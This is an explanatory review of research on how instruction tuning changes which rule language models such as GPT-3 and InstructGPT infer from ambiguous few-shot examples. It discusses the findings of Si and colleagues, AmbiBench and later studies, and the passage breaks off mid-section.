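# How instruction tuning changes what language models learn from a few examples

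## Base models, instruction tuning and learning from a few examples

A large language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Given six labelled reviews and a seventh without a label, it will normally supply the missing label. But six examples almost always fit more than one rule, so the answer depends partly on which rules the model was already more likely to follow before it was given any examples. Researchers call this tendency to follow one rule over another when the examples fit both an "inductive bias".

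Instruction tuning takes a model that has only learned to predict text and trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. This makes the model much easier to work with, but it may also change which rule the model infers from the same examples. That matters to anyone who relies on examples in a prompt to show the model which rule they intend.

### Base models and in-context learning

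A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until these probabilities fit a very large collection of text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper, because the web contains both.

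A prompt is the text that a user supplies to a model. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, consisting of an input and its label or output. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations without changing the model's weights. The approach became prominent with GPT-3, the OpenAI base model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the public web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and a smaller set of selected web pages. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for ten to a hundred demonstrations.

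Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as would fit in its input (few-shot). For a multiple-choice task, they wrote out the demonstrations, added the test input, and counted the candidate answer that GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its choice. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

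A second test, LAMBADA, shows more clearly what demonstrations contribute. The task is to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a base model also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single solved exercise gave only 72.5%, which is worse than none, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern. The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the solved exercises showed GPT-3 what sort of answer to give, and they can hardly have taught it anything about the stories.

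Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model given a few examples learns a new task or recognises one it saw in pretraining, and they chose terms that cover both. They also reported that GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks when given demonstrations, including natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Tuning on datasets rewritten as instructions

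One way to tune a base model is to reuse existing datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each that described the task in ordinary words. A film review from a sentiment dataset, for example, would be paired with a question about whether it was positive or negative. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so that the model might have to write a review with a given sentiment. The team then trained a Google base model with 137 billion weights further on the whole mixture and named the result FLAN.

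To check that FLAN had learned more than the tasks in its tuning mixture, its developers sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and tested each cluster on a version of the model tuned without that cluster. Without demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Versions tuned on the same inputs and outputs but without instructions did much worse on unseen tasks.

In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, however, tuning lowered performance on unseen tasks, possibly because the tuning tasks used up the small models' capacity. Tuning also helped with only three of seven tasks that already looked like plain text continuation. Wei and colleagues found that demonstrations still improved performance after tuning in every task cluster, most of all where the output has a complicated format.

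Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built a model, T0, along similar lines. They used prompts from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary their style. T0 had 11 billion weights and matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types absent from T0's tuning. Google later applied the recipe to PaLM, a family of base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and called the tuned versions Flan-PaLM. Each tuned model can therefore be compared with a known base model.

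These projects differ in their use of demonstrations during tuning, which matters for in-context learning. T0 was tuned mainly on instructions without demonstrations. FLAN's few-shot variant was trained on prompts with up to 16 demonstrations, and Flan-PaLM's tuning data also included demonstrations, according to Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Models tuned with demonstrations have therefore been trained on examples in prompts, but the labels in those examples nearly always had their ordinary meanings.

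### InstructGPT's three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 using data from people's judgments of what a good response looks like. One of their samples shows the problem they wanted to fix. Given an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while the tuned model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

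The procedure has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts and GPT-3 was trained to predict those responses token by token.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to turn a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a score $r(x,y)$ that agrees with the rankings. For each pair in which a contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training reduces the loss

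$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model from the first step writes responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

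Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to its response, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the supervised model gives to the same response. The second term penalizes drifting from the supervised model, with $\beta$ set to 0.02. The version OpenAI's team called InstructGPT was also trained to predict ordinary pretraining text during this step. Contractors preferred its outputs 85% of the time over GPT-3's, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

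Much stronger models have replaced GPT-3, InstructGPT and PaLM, but developers still pretrain a model first and tune it afterwards. The term "post-training" covers everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning.

A good part of the first step of InstructGPT's training, supervised fine-tuning, seems to have been practice at in-context learning, and perhaps most of it was. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised training set. They invented some freely and based others on use cases that customers had described. For few-shot prompts, a contractor wrote an instruction and several query-and-response pairs, and the team turned $K$ pairs into $K$ training examples, each with the other $K-1$ pairs as demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues give this multiplication as the reason contractors' prompts so outnumber customers' prompts, but their table of dataset sizes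 doesn't count few-shot prompts separately. The average lengths suggest that many of the contractors' prompts were lists of demonstrations ending in a short label, since these prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers 38, compared with 153 and 88 for customers' prompts.

When a training prompt consisted of examples, contractors had to infer what its writer wanted, so the model's practice included their guesses. The guidelines for the final evaluations include a similar prompt, a series of film reviews with their sentiments, which contractors should read as a request for the sentiment of the last review. The reward model also started from a network already trained on public datasets, including MultiNLI (natural language inference) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), although the team got similar results from other starting points.

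Tuning also lowered scores on many public benchmarks, "particularly in the few-shot setting", when the third step didn't include pretraining text. Adding that text reversed most of the drop. The scores below are for the largest models, with demonstrations in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised step only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
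| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choice of an ending (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, natural language inference (accuracy, %) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Natural language inference, in the last row, is the exception. Every tuned version did better than GPT-3 with the same kind of prompt, and a gap of 15 points is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 277 test questions. But we can't tell why from a benchmark score. The tuned models may have made more use of the demonstrations, or they may have needed them less because they could already do the task.

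### Two rules that fit the same examples

Testing which rule a model infers requires examples that fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt in which every positive film review is labelled 1 and every negative restaurant review is labelled 0. The model must then label a positive restaurant review.

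| Review | Place in the test | Label if the rule is sentiment | Label if the rule is topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | Demonstration | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, restaurant | Demonstration | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, restaurant | Test case | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, film | Test case | 0 | 1 |

Someone who thinks the labels mark sentiment will answer 1, while someone who thinks they separate films from restaurants will answer 0. Both rules fit every demonstration, and a hundred more reviews of the same two kinds would not help to choose between them. The labels are bare digits, so they don't indicate which rule is intended. Either answer could be correct, since a user might want to sort reviews either way. Because the demonstrations don't settle the choice, it has to come from the learner.

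Demonstrations like these are ambiguous because two features of the input, here sentiment and topic, predict the labels equally well. One positive restaurant review with the label 1 would resolve the ambiguity, because only sentiment predicts that label. Such an example is a disambiguating demonstration.

A single answer is weak evidence of which rule a model follows, because a model that tends to print 1 would seem to follow sentiment on the restaurant review and topic on the negative film review. Researchers therefore use many test cases, half of each kind, and measure the share of answers that agree with each rule, called the feature accuracy for that rule. Because the rules disagree on every test case, the two shares add up to 1, and a value of 0.5 means the model has no overall preference.

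### Two expectations about tuning

Suppose a base model and its tuned version both get the film and restaurant prompt. One expectation is that pretraining supplies both the ability to infer a task and the preferences that go with it, and that tuning only makes that ability easier to use. The two models would then favour the same rule, but the tuned model would apply it more consistently and give cleaner answers in the right format.

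Instruction tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also found that GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prefix received about the same ratings on customers' prompts as GPT-3 tuned on roughly a million examples from the FLAN or T0 collections. If a good prefix can match that much training, the base model probably already had much of the ability.

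The other expectation is that tuning changes the rule itself. Tuning data repeatedly pairs familiar tasks with their conventional answers. A model can do well on it by automatically treating labelled reviews as a sentiment task, and it may keep doing so when the user meant something else. The base and tuned models would then apply different rules to the same prompt, as Si and colleagues found on some tasks for GPT-3 and a related instruction-tuned model.

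Lu and colleagues also ask what such a change would consist of. Tuning might make a model better at learning how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, or it might make the model rely more on what the label words ordinarily mean. Either would raise scores on a normal benchmark, where a positive review is labeled "positive" and the pairing and the meaning agree. Distinguishing the two explanations requires prompts in which the pairing and the meaning conflict, such as reviews with swapped labels.

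## Which feature GPT-3 and InstructGPT adopt when the examples fit two rules

The most direct test of these two expectations dates from January 2023, when Si and colleagues gave ambiguous demonstrations to two OpenAI models. They compared davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model that they count as InstructGPT. The two models also differed in their pretraining data. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

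The two models often followed different features. On pairs of sentences, for example, davinci tended to sort by the kind of document they came from, while text-davinci-002 tended to sort by whether the first sentence implied the second. This difference doesn't necessarily show a change of preference, because on some tasks davinci may have been unable to follow the rule it used less. The best evidence for a changed preference comes from a comparison that barely shows up in the averages.

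### How the test works

In this test, a feature is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every text. The dataset was built for the default feature $h_1$, and the researchers made the alternative feature $h_2$ coincide with it in the demonstrations. In the film and restaurant example, $h_1$ is 1 for a positive review and $h_2$ is 1 for a film review. Every demonstration $x$ has the label $y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$, and every test case has $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$.

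A prompt full of demonstrations turns a language model into a classifier, $f$. For a test text $x$, $f(x)$ is whichever of the two labels gets the higher probability as the continuation of the prompt. The feature accuracy for a feature $h$, or the share of answers that agree with it, is then

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)],$$

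where $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test cases and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A score near 50% is hard to interpret. A model could get it by following each feature half the time, by guessing at random, or by printing the same digit every time, since each feature calls for a 1 on half the test cases.

Si and colleagues built each prompt from 16 demonstrations in random order, eight labelled 0 and eight labelled 1. Each demonstration consisted of the word "Input", the text, the word "Label" and the digit. For each pair of features, they drew three sets of demonstrations and averaged the results on 1,200 test cases, half of each kind. They also calibrated the label probabilities to correct for a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input.

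With 1,200 cases, chance alone can move a score near 50% by two or three points, and the choice of demonstrations probably moves it more. With only three draws, a gap of a few points between the models is weak evidence that they differ. The important gaps below are far larger.

The texts came from public datasets for four tasks:

- For sentiment, the researchers combined film reviews from IMDb with reviews of restaurants and services from Yelp. The alternative features were the review's source, its length, its final punctuation mark, whether it contained a particular word ("food" or "nice") and whether it had a word in capitals.
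- For toxicity, they used comments from CivilComments. The alternatives were the gender, sexuality, religion or race that a comment mentions, along with its length and capitals.
- For entailment, they used MultiNLI, where the label records whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The alternatives were genre (government documents against fiction or telephone conversations), whether the hypothesis is shorter than the premise, whether it contains a negation, and lexical overlap, which means that all its words also appear in the premise.
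- For question answering, they used the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The alternatives were the question word ("is" or "was" against "do", "does" or "did"), lexical overlap between question and passage, whether the question asks if two things are the same, and the length of the passage.

### The averages, and what genre does to them

The table gives each model's accuracy on the default feature, in percent, averaged over the alternatives. The remaining answers followed the alternative feature.

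| Default feature | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-002) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Answer to the question | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Sentiment | 89.3 | 97.3 |

On entailment and question answering, the base model's answers matched the default feature in a minority of cases, while the tuned model's matched it in a clear majority. Si and colleagues conclude that davinci tends to prefer shallow features on these tasks, whereas text-davinci-002 tends to prefer the feature the dataset is about. They found that neither model had a clear preference on toxicity and that both strongly preferred sentiment.

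"Shallow" is a poor description of what davinci followed on entailment, because the average depends so heavily on genre. When the alternative was genre, davinci's accuracy on entailment was only 11.5%, so it sorted nearly nine in ten pairs by genre. The tuned model's accuracy was 65.9%. Unlike counting words, telling a government document from a piece of fiction takes some grasp of what the text is about.

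Genre also counts twice in the average, once with fiction and once with telephone conversations. Without genre, davinci's average accuracy on entailment rises from 31.9% to about 45%, close to an even split, while the tuned model's stays at about 66%. The three remaining alternatives really are superficial, and davinci clearly favored only one of them, lexical overlap, which it followed in 69.5% of its answers. It followed length in 52.3%, close to an even split, and negation in 41.9%, less often than it followed entailment.

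The question-answering results fit the summary better. All four alternatives are superficial, and davinci followed each of them more often than the correct answer, though only mildly so, between 58.9% and 66.0% of the time.

### Could the base model follow the default feature at all?

Feature accuracy is good evidence of a preference only if the model can use either feature. If davinci can't judge entailment, for example, it will appear to prefer almost any other feature paired with entailment.

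One of Si and colleagues' later experiments provides a check on this, though they didn't design it for that purpose. They replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with disambiguating ones, whose labels matched only the intended feature. That feature then predicted all 16 labels, while the other predicted only eight, no better than chance. A model that can follow the intended feature, and can learn from examples that it should, would therefore be expected to follow it in this experiment.

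The table compares these results with those from ambiguous examples for entailment and question answering. The "ambiguous" and "default shown" columns give percent accuracy on the default feature, and the "alternative shown" columns give it on the alternative feature.

| Pair of features | Base: ambiguous | Base: default shown | Base: alternative shown | Tuned: ambiguous | Tuned: default shown | Tuned: alternative shown |
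|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment or genre | 11.5 | 53.4 | 93.5 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| Entailment or length | 47.7 | 54.5 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 40.1 |
| Entailment or negation | 58.1 | 49.7 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 35.4 |
| Entailment or overlap | 30.5 | 54.9 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 51.9 |
| Answer or question word | 39.8 | 63.5 | 68.9 | 79.7 | 77.2 | 31.1 |
| Answer or overlap | 41.1 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 33.9 |
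| Answer or question structure | 34.0 | 49.3 | 83.7 | 68.0 | 72.3 | 38.0 |
| Answer or passage length | 37.8 | 48.4 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 37.9 |

Davinci's average accuracy on entailment was just 53.2% with eight demonstrations that only entailment could explain. The examples stopped it from sorting by genre, but it didn't start sorting by entailment and seems to have ended up close to guessing. None of the other prompts did better, and davinci's accuracy on entailment never rose above 58.1% against any alternative.

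This agrees with Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-3 performed poorly on natural language inference even with demonstrations in the prompt. Their tests weren't designed to make a second feature compete with entailment. So davinci may have followed genre because it could detect genre but not entailment. If so, a large part of the difference between the models on this task is a difference in skill.

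Whether the model prefers genre or is just bad at the other rule matters for choosing a remedy, because better examples won't help much if the model can't do the task they illustrate. It also matters for working out what tuning changed. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict the model's labels, which will follow genre either way. For that purpose, it is fair to call being bad at one rule an inductive bias, since it can lead a learner to adopt another.

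The tuned model's results on entailment and genre are easier to interpret as a preference because it could follow either feature. It reached 79.2% on entailment when the demonstrations showed entailment and 75.7% on genre when they showed genre. When the demonstrations fit both features, it chose entailment about two-thirds of the time.

In question answering, the base model davinci could often answer the questions, but 16 examples with digits as labels, half of them disambiguating, weren't enough to get it to do so. Disambiguating demonstrations brought it to only 54.1% on average. When Si and colleagues replaced the digits with the words "yes" and "no", its accuracy on the answer rose from 38.2% to 68.8%.

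The same change of label words raised the tuned model from 73.4% to 81.4%. The two models were about 13 points apart with natural labels and 35 points apart with ambiguous digits. If the 13-point gap roughly measures the difference in skill, skill explains only part of the 35-point gap. The measure is rough because "yes" after a question is ordinary text, which may make the task easier for a base model. Natural labels helped little with entailment. Labels of "yes" and "no" after the word "Entailed?" raised davinci from 31.9% to 38.4%.

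The tie on toxicity is weak evidence about the models' preferences. Even when the demonstrations showed that toxicity was the rule, davinci averaged 51.1% and text-davinci-002 57.5%, and neither model scored much above 60% with any other prompt. Perhaps neither could reproduce the human judgments behind the toxicity labels from a few examples.

The toxicity results, however, suggest that a model doesn't always follow a feature just because it can recognise it. Both models could sort comments by the religion they mention. When each demonstration came with a sentence explaining that religion was the reason for its label, the base model, davinci, reached 90.2% and the tuned model, text-davinci-002, reached 94.3%. Yet with ambiguous demonstrations, davinci followed religion only 48.6% of the time and text-davinci-002 58.0%, even though religion was much the easier of the two rules.

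### Film reviews and restaurant reviews again

The cleanest comparison is between sentiment and source, the film and restaurant prompt from the previous section. Both models could easily follow either rule. Davinci sorted reviews by sentiment between 92.0% and 98.4% of the time when the alternative was length, punctuation, capitals or a keyword. It sorted by source 99.7% of the time when the demonstrations made clear that source was the rule. The tuned model did about as well at both.

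With ambiguous demonstrations, davinci answered by sentiment 56.1% of the time and by source 43.9%. The tuned model answered by sentiment 92.4% of the time and by source 7.6%. This 36-point shift is slightly larger than the average shifts on entailment and question answering, and a difference in skill doesn't easily explain it.

This difference looks much smaller in the averages for sentiment, 89.3% and 97.3%, because davinci already followed sentiment so consistently against every other alternative that tuning could change little. Si and colleagues say the two models have similar preferences in their sentiment experiments, which is true for most of the alternatives but not this one.

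A review's source is also about as meaningful a feature as its sentiment, since a model can recognise a restaurant review only from its subject matter. The same goes for genre in the entailment task. In both cases the tuned model moved towards the label that the dataset was built for, which is not obviously the more meaningful of the two. "Tuning makes a model follow the conventional label" therefore describes these results better than "tuning makes a model follow meaning".

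This comparison covers only one pair of features and three sets of demonstrations, and the two models differ in more than their tuning. Davinci's average of 56.1% could come from following sentiment with some sets of demonstrations and source with others, or from switching between the two within each set. Either way, only the tuned model showed a consistent preference here.

### Steering the models towards one feature

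Si and colleagues then tried to make each model adopt a particular feature. They made four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

- They replaced the digits with label words that describe the feature, such as "positive" and "negative" for sentiment or "short" and "long" for length.
- They put an instruction before the demonstrations, naming the feature and the meaning of each digit.
- They added an explanation to each demonstration, placed between the text and the label. For punctuation, it said that the review ends with an exclamation mark and that the answer is therefore 1.
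- They made half the demonstrations disambiguating, as described above.

The table gives the average percent accuracy on the intended feature without any of these changes, and then the percentage points each change added. The columns for the default feature leave out sentiment, which both models already followed.

| Change to the prompt | Towards default: base | Towards default: tuned | Towards alternative: base | Towards alternative: tuned |
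|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Descriptive label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The models differed most in how they responded to instructions. Instructing the models to use the default feature raised text-davinci-002's score by 12.2 points and davinci's by only 1.6. Instructing davinci to use the alternative feature slightly lowered its score.

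In an extreme case, instructing the tuned model to predict whether a review came from IMDb or Yelp raised its accuracy on source from 7.6% to 98.9%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of the base model, davinci, from 43.9% to 22.4%, so davinci sorted by sentiment more often when told to sort by source. Perhaps a sentence about predicting something from a review made the prompt look even more like a standard sentiment task.

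Si and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations or disambiguating demonstrations, rather than instructions, with base models. They say all four methods can work with tuned models. Neither model was easy to steer towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length or lexical overlap.

In the entailment task, davinci followed lexical overlap 69.5% of the time when the demonstrations were ambiguous, and every attempt to encourage this either lowered the figure or left it about the same. Adding explanations lowered it to 50.0%, the score of a model that always gives the same label. If davinci had been checking whether the words of one sentence appeared in the other, examples that supported this rule should have helped. It may instead have been following something that tends to occur with overlap.

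### How well examples override a preference

People who write few-shot prompts mostly rely on the examples to convey the rule, so it matters which model adjusts more when the examples rule out its usual choice. When the examples fit only the alternative feature, the tuned model gained slightly more on average than the base model, 21.1 points against 18.6. But it started much lower and ended at 51.6%, while the base model ended at 65.5%.

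The comparison is fairer for sentiment, because both models began by following it almost every time for most of the alternatives. The table gives percentage accuracy on the alternative feature before and after Si and colleagues included eight demonstrations that contradicted sentiment.

| Alternative feature | Base: ambiguous | Base: alternative shown | Tuned: ambiguous | Tuned: alternative shown |
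|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 1.7 | 26.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Length | 1.6 | 64.8 | 1.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 8.0 | 56.5 | 1.6 | 43.8 |
| Keyword ("food" or "nice") | 4.5 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 34.3 |
| Source | 43.9 | 99.7 | 7.6 | 99.3 |

The most striking case is punctuation, where the prompt contained eight reviews whose labels went against their sentiment, but text-davinci-002 still labeled 98% of the test reviews by sentiment. The same kind of prompt did affect davinci. The difference was similar for length, where davinci reached 64.8% and text-davinci-002 reached 23.9% from almost identical starting points.

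Davinci still followed sentiment on 73% of the test reviews, so we can't say it learned the punctuation rule. A model's score for following a superficial feature can also rise from near zero towards 50% just because its answers become erratic. Test cases on which both features give the same answer would help rule this out, since a model following either rule would get them right and an erratic one would not. Si and colleagues report no such cases. Of the superficial features, only length took davinci clearly above 50%, so the safest conclusion is that counterexamples weakened its preference for sentiment more than they weakened the tuned model's.

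The source feature is an exception. The tuned model strongly preferred sentiment to source when the examples were ambiguous, but eight disambiguating demonstrations completely reversed this preference.

Si and colleagues suspect that features such as lexical overlap are harder for models to recognise. This can't be the full explanation, because text-davinci-002 could recognise the question word in BoolQ. With the label words "be" and "do", it followed the question word 99.9% of the time. With digits as labels and eight demonstrations that pointed to the question word, it did so only 31.1% of the time, up from 20.3%, and mostly kept answering the questions.

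Davinci reached 68.9% with the same evidence, but it started at 60.2%, so the examples moved it no further than they moved the tuned model. The evidence that tuning makes a model less responsive to examples is therefore strongest for sentiment, though even for sentiment it depends on the feature.

### Later tests

Si and colleagues tested only these two models, on binary versions of four common tasks and with features they chose by hand. They suggested trying the experiment on other models. Several later studies use similar prompts, but no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer base model and its tuned version. In February 2026, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* still cited the GPT-3 results as evidence that models have systematic preferences when a prompt is ambiguous.

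The closest study is by Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They gave models eight demonstrations that turn a statement into a question. Every demonstration fits two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For a sentence such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks," the first, which is the grammatical rule, gives a question that begins with "Haven't", and the second gives one that begins with "Have". In another task, models had to change past-tense verbs to the present tense, and the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun.

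Mueller and colleagues also checked whether each model had learned the task by testing it on sentences where both rules give the same result, a control missing from the earlier study. An early tuned GPT-3 and one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this check, so their errors on the other sentences aren't evidence of a preference for the positional rule.

Among OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002, a base model with a lot of computer code in its pretraining data, followed the grammatical rules most often. It did better than text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made by tuning it. Another tuned model, text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did worse still on sentences where the two rules give different answers, though it did as well as the others where they give the same answer. Mueller and colleagues call their finding about reinforcement learning preliminary,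 and each test set had only 100 sentences. Even so, the results go against any general claim that tuning moves models towards the deeper rule.

Some evidence on newer models suggests the opposite. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) describes a task in which a prompt introduces a made-up concept as a kind of something familiar, and the model has to work out which properties the concept inherits. The examples allow a shallow shortcut. Base models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9b took the shortcut to some extent but still scored well above chance, especially when the prompt included instructions. Tuned models were "substantially more robust" than their base versions.

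Some of that robustness may be misleading, however, because tuned models sometimes favoured answers in a particular position so strongly that this preference outweighed the shortcut. These models avoided the shallow rule without following the intended one.

Other studies show that preferences between rules also appear in later models, but they don't compare a base model with its tuned version. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) gave GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fit two rules, either copying the first bit or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule, copying the first bit. They also found a similar preference for simple explanations in small models they had trained from scratch to predict sequences, so this kind of preference doesn't require instruction tuning.

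*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares ambiguous demonstrations with ones that identify a single rule, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Both models were more accurate when the demonstrations identified a single rule, and this advantage generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight.

The result that most complicates any comparison of this sort concerns base models alone. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the open model OLMo3-32B saved at different points in its pretraining. In one test, the prompt contains simple sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the sequence. The model can either do the arithmetic or continue counting.

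OLMo3-32B gave the arithmetically correct answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, including mathematical word problems, stayed stable throughout pretraining, so it's unlikely that the model temporarily lost the ability to do arithmetic.

Wen and colleagues saw similar swings across several kinds of test. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Larger models also had swings on harder tasks. These tests compare a pattern in the answers with the task itself, which isn't quite the same as comparing two features of a text. But if preferences between features are similarly unstable, the difference between a base model and its tuned version depends partly on when the developer stopped pretraining. A convincing repeat of the 2023 test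 would need several late versions of the base model as well as the final one.

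## Other comparisons of OpenAI's models, and why they cannot isolate instruction tuning

Like Si and colleagues, three other studies from 2022 and 2023 compared OpenAI's base models with its tuned ones. They tested how well the models find a rule in a few examples, how well they can put the rule into words, and whether they follow grammar or word position. The largest tuned models did far better than davinci, the GPT-3 base model, on the first two tests, but a base model did best on the third.

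Part of this conflict probably comes from the choice of base model. All three studies used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a newer base model, code-davinci-002, rather than on davinci.

### Finding the intended feature

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a set of six tasks in which a model labels sentences X or Y according to one feature. The features come in three pairs, and the sentences in each task vary in both features of a pair.

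| One feature | The other feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal subject | Indoor or outdoor location | The researcher is in the meadow. |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | He is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

None of these AmbiBench features is the usual label of a well-known dataset. Si and colleagues always paired such a label with another feature, so their tuned model could default to a familiar task. A tuned model has much less opportunity to do that on AmbiBench.

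In the main experiment, the prompt opens with an instruction that does not name the feature. The model then labels 20 sentences one at a time, seeing the correct label after each. Tamkin and colleagues ran 720 of these prompts on each model. They also gave the task to 96 people, 16 for each feature, and each person labeled one series of 20 sentences.

The design makes it possible to work out how much evidence the examples contain. Each sentence gets both its features at random. After the first labelled sentence, one rule for each feature still fits, and every later sentence has an even chance of separating the two. The probability that both rules still fit after $n$ labelled sentences is therefore

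$$2^{-(n-1)} \quad \text{for } n \geq 1,$$

which is one half after two sentences and one in sixteen after five. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with an ideal learner that answers at random until the examples separate the rules and makes no mistakes afterwards. Its expected accuracy on the next sentence is $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 75% after two labelled sentences and 97% after five. (A perfect learner would do slightly better, because the two rules agree on half the sentences even before the examples separate them.)

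The first few sentences nearly always resolve the ambiguity. After that, the test measures how well a model learns the rule that the examples have identified, rather than which rule it prefers when two rules fit the examples.

The largest tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, found the intended feature more reliably than the human participants. The participants did about as well as two base models, OpenAI's curie (6.7 billion weights) and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion). Davinci did worse than curie despite being 26 times its size. At curie's size, the tuned model, text-curie-001, scored below the base model. Every model did much worse than the ideal learner.

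Formatting doesn't explain the low scores, because even the smallest models reliably answered X or Y by the end of a prompt. The comparison with people is less reliable, since participants may have been tired or distracted by the time they reached the later sentences. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman.

Davinci did poorly, but another base model of about the same size did as well as people. Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci therefore starts from an unusually low baseline and could overstate the effect of tuning.

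On AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 learned from examples much better than davinci did. This limits what we can conclude from Si and colleagues' sentiment tests, where the same model kept labelling reviews by sentiment despite eight counterexamples. Perhaps tuned models keep doing a familiar task when they recognise one, and otherwise learn well from examples. That would fit both results, though neither study tested it.

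### Two examples and an instruction

A smaller AmbiBench experiment comes closer to testing preferences. The prompt has two demonstrations, one for each label, and either feature explains the labels. The model must then label a third sentence, for which the two features give different labels.

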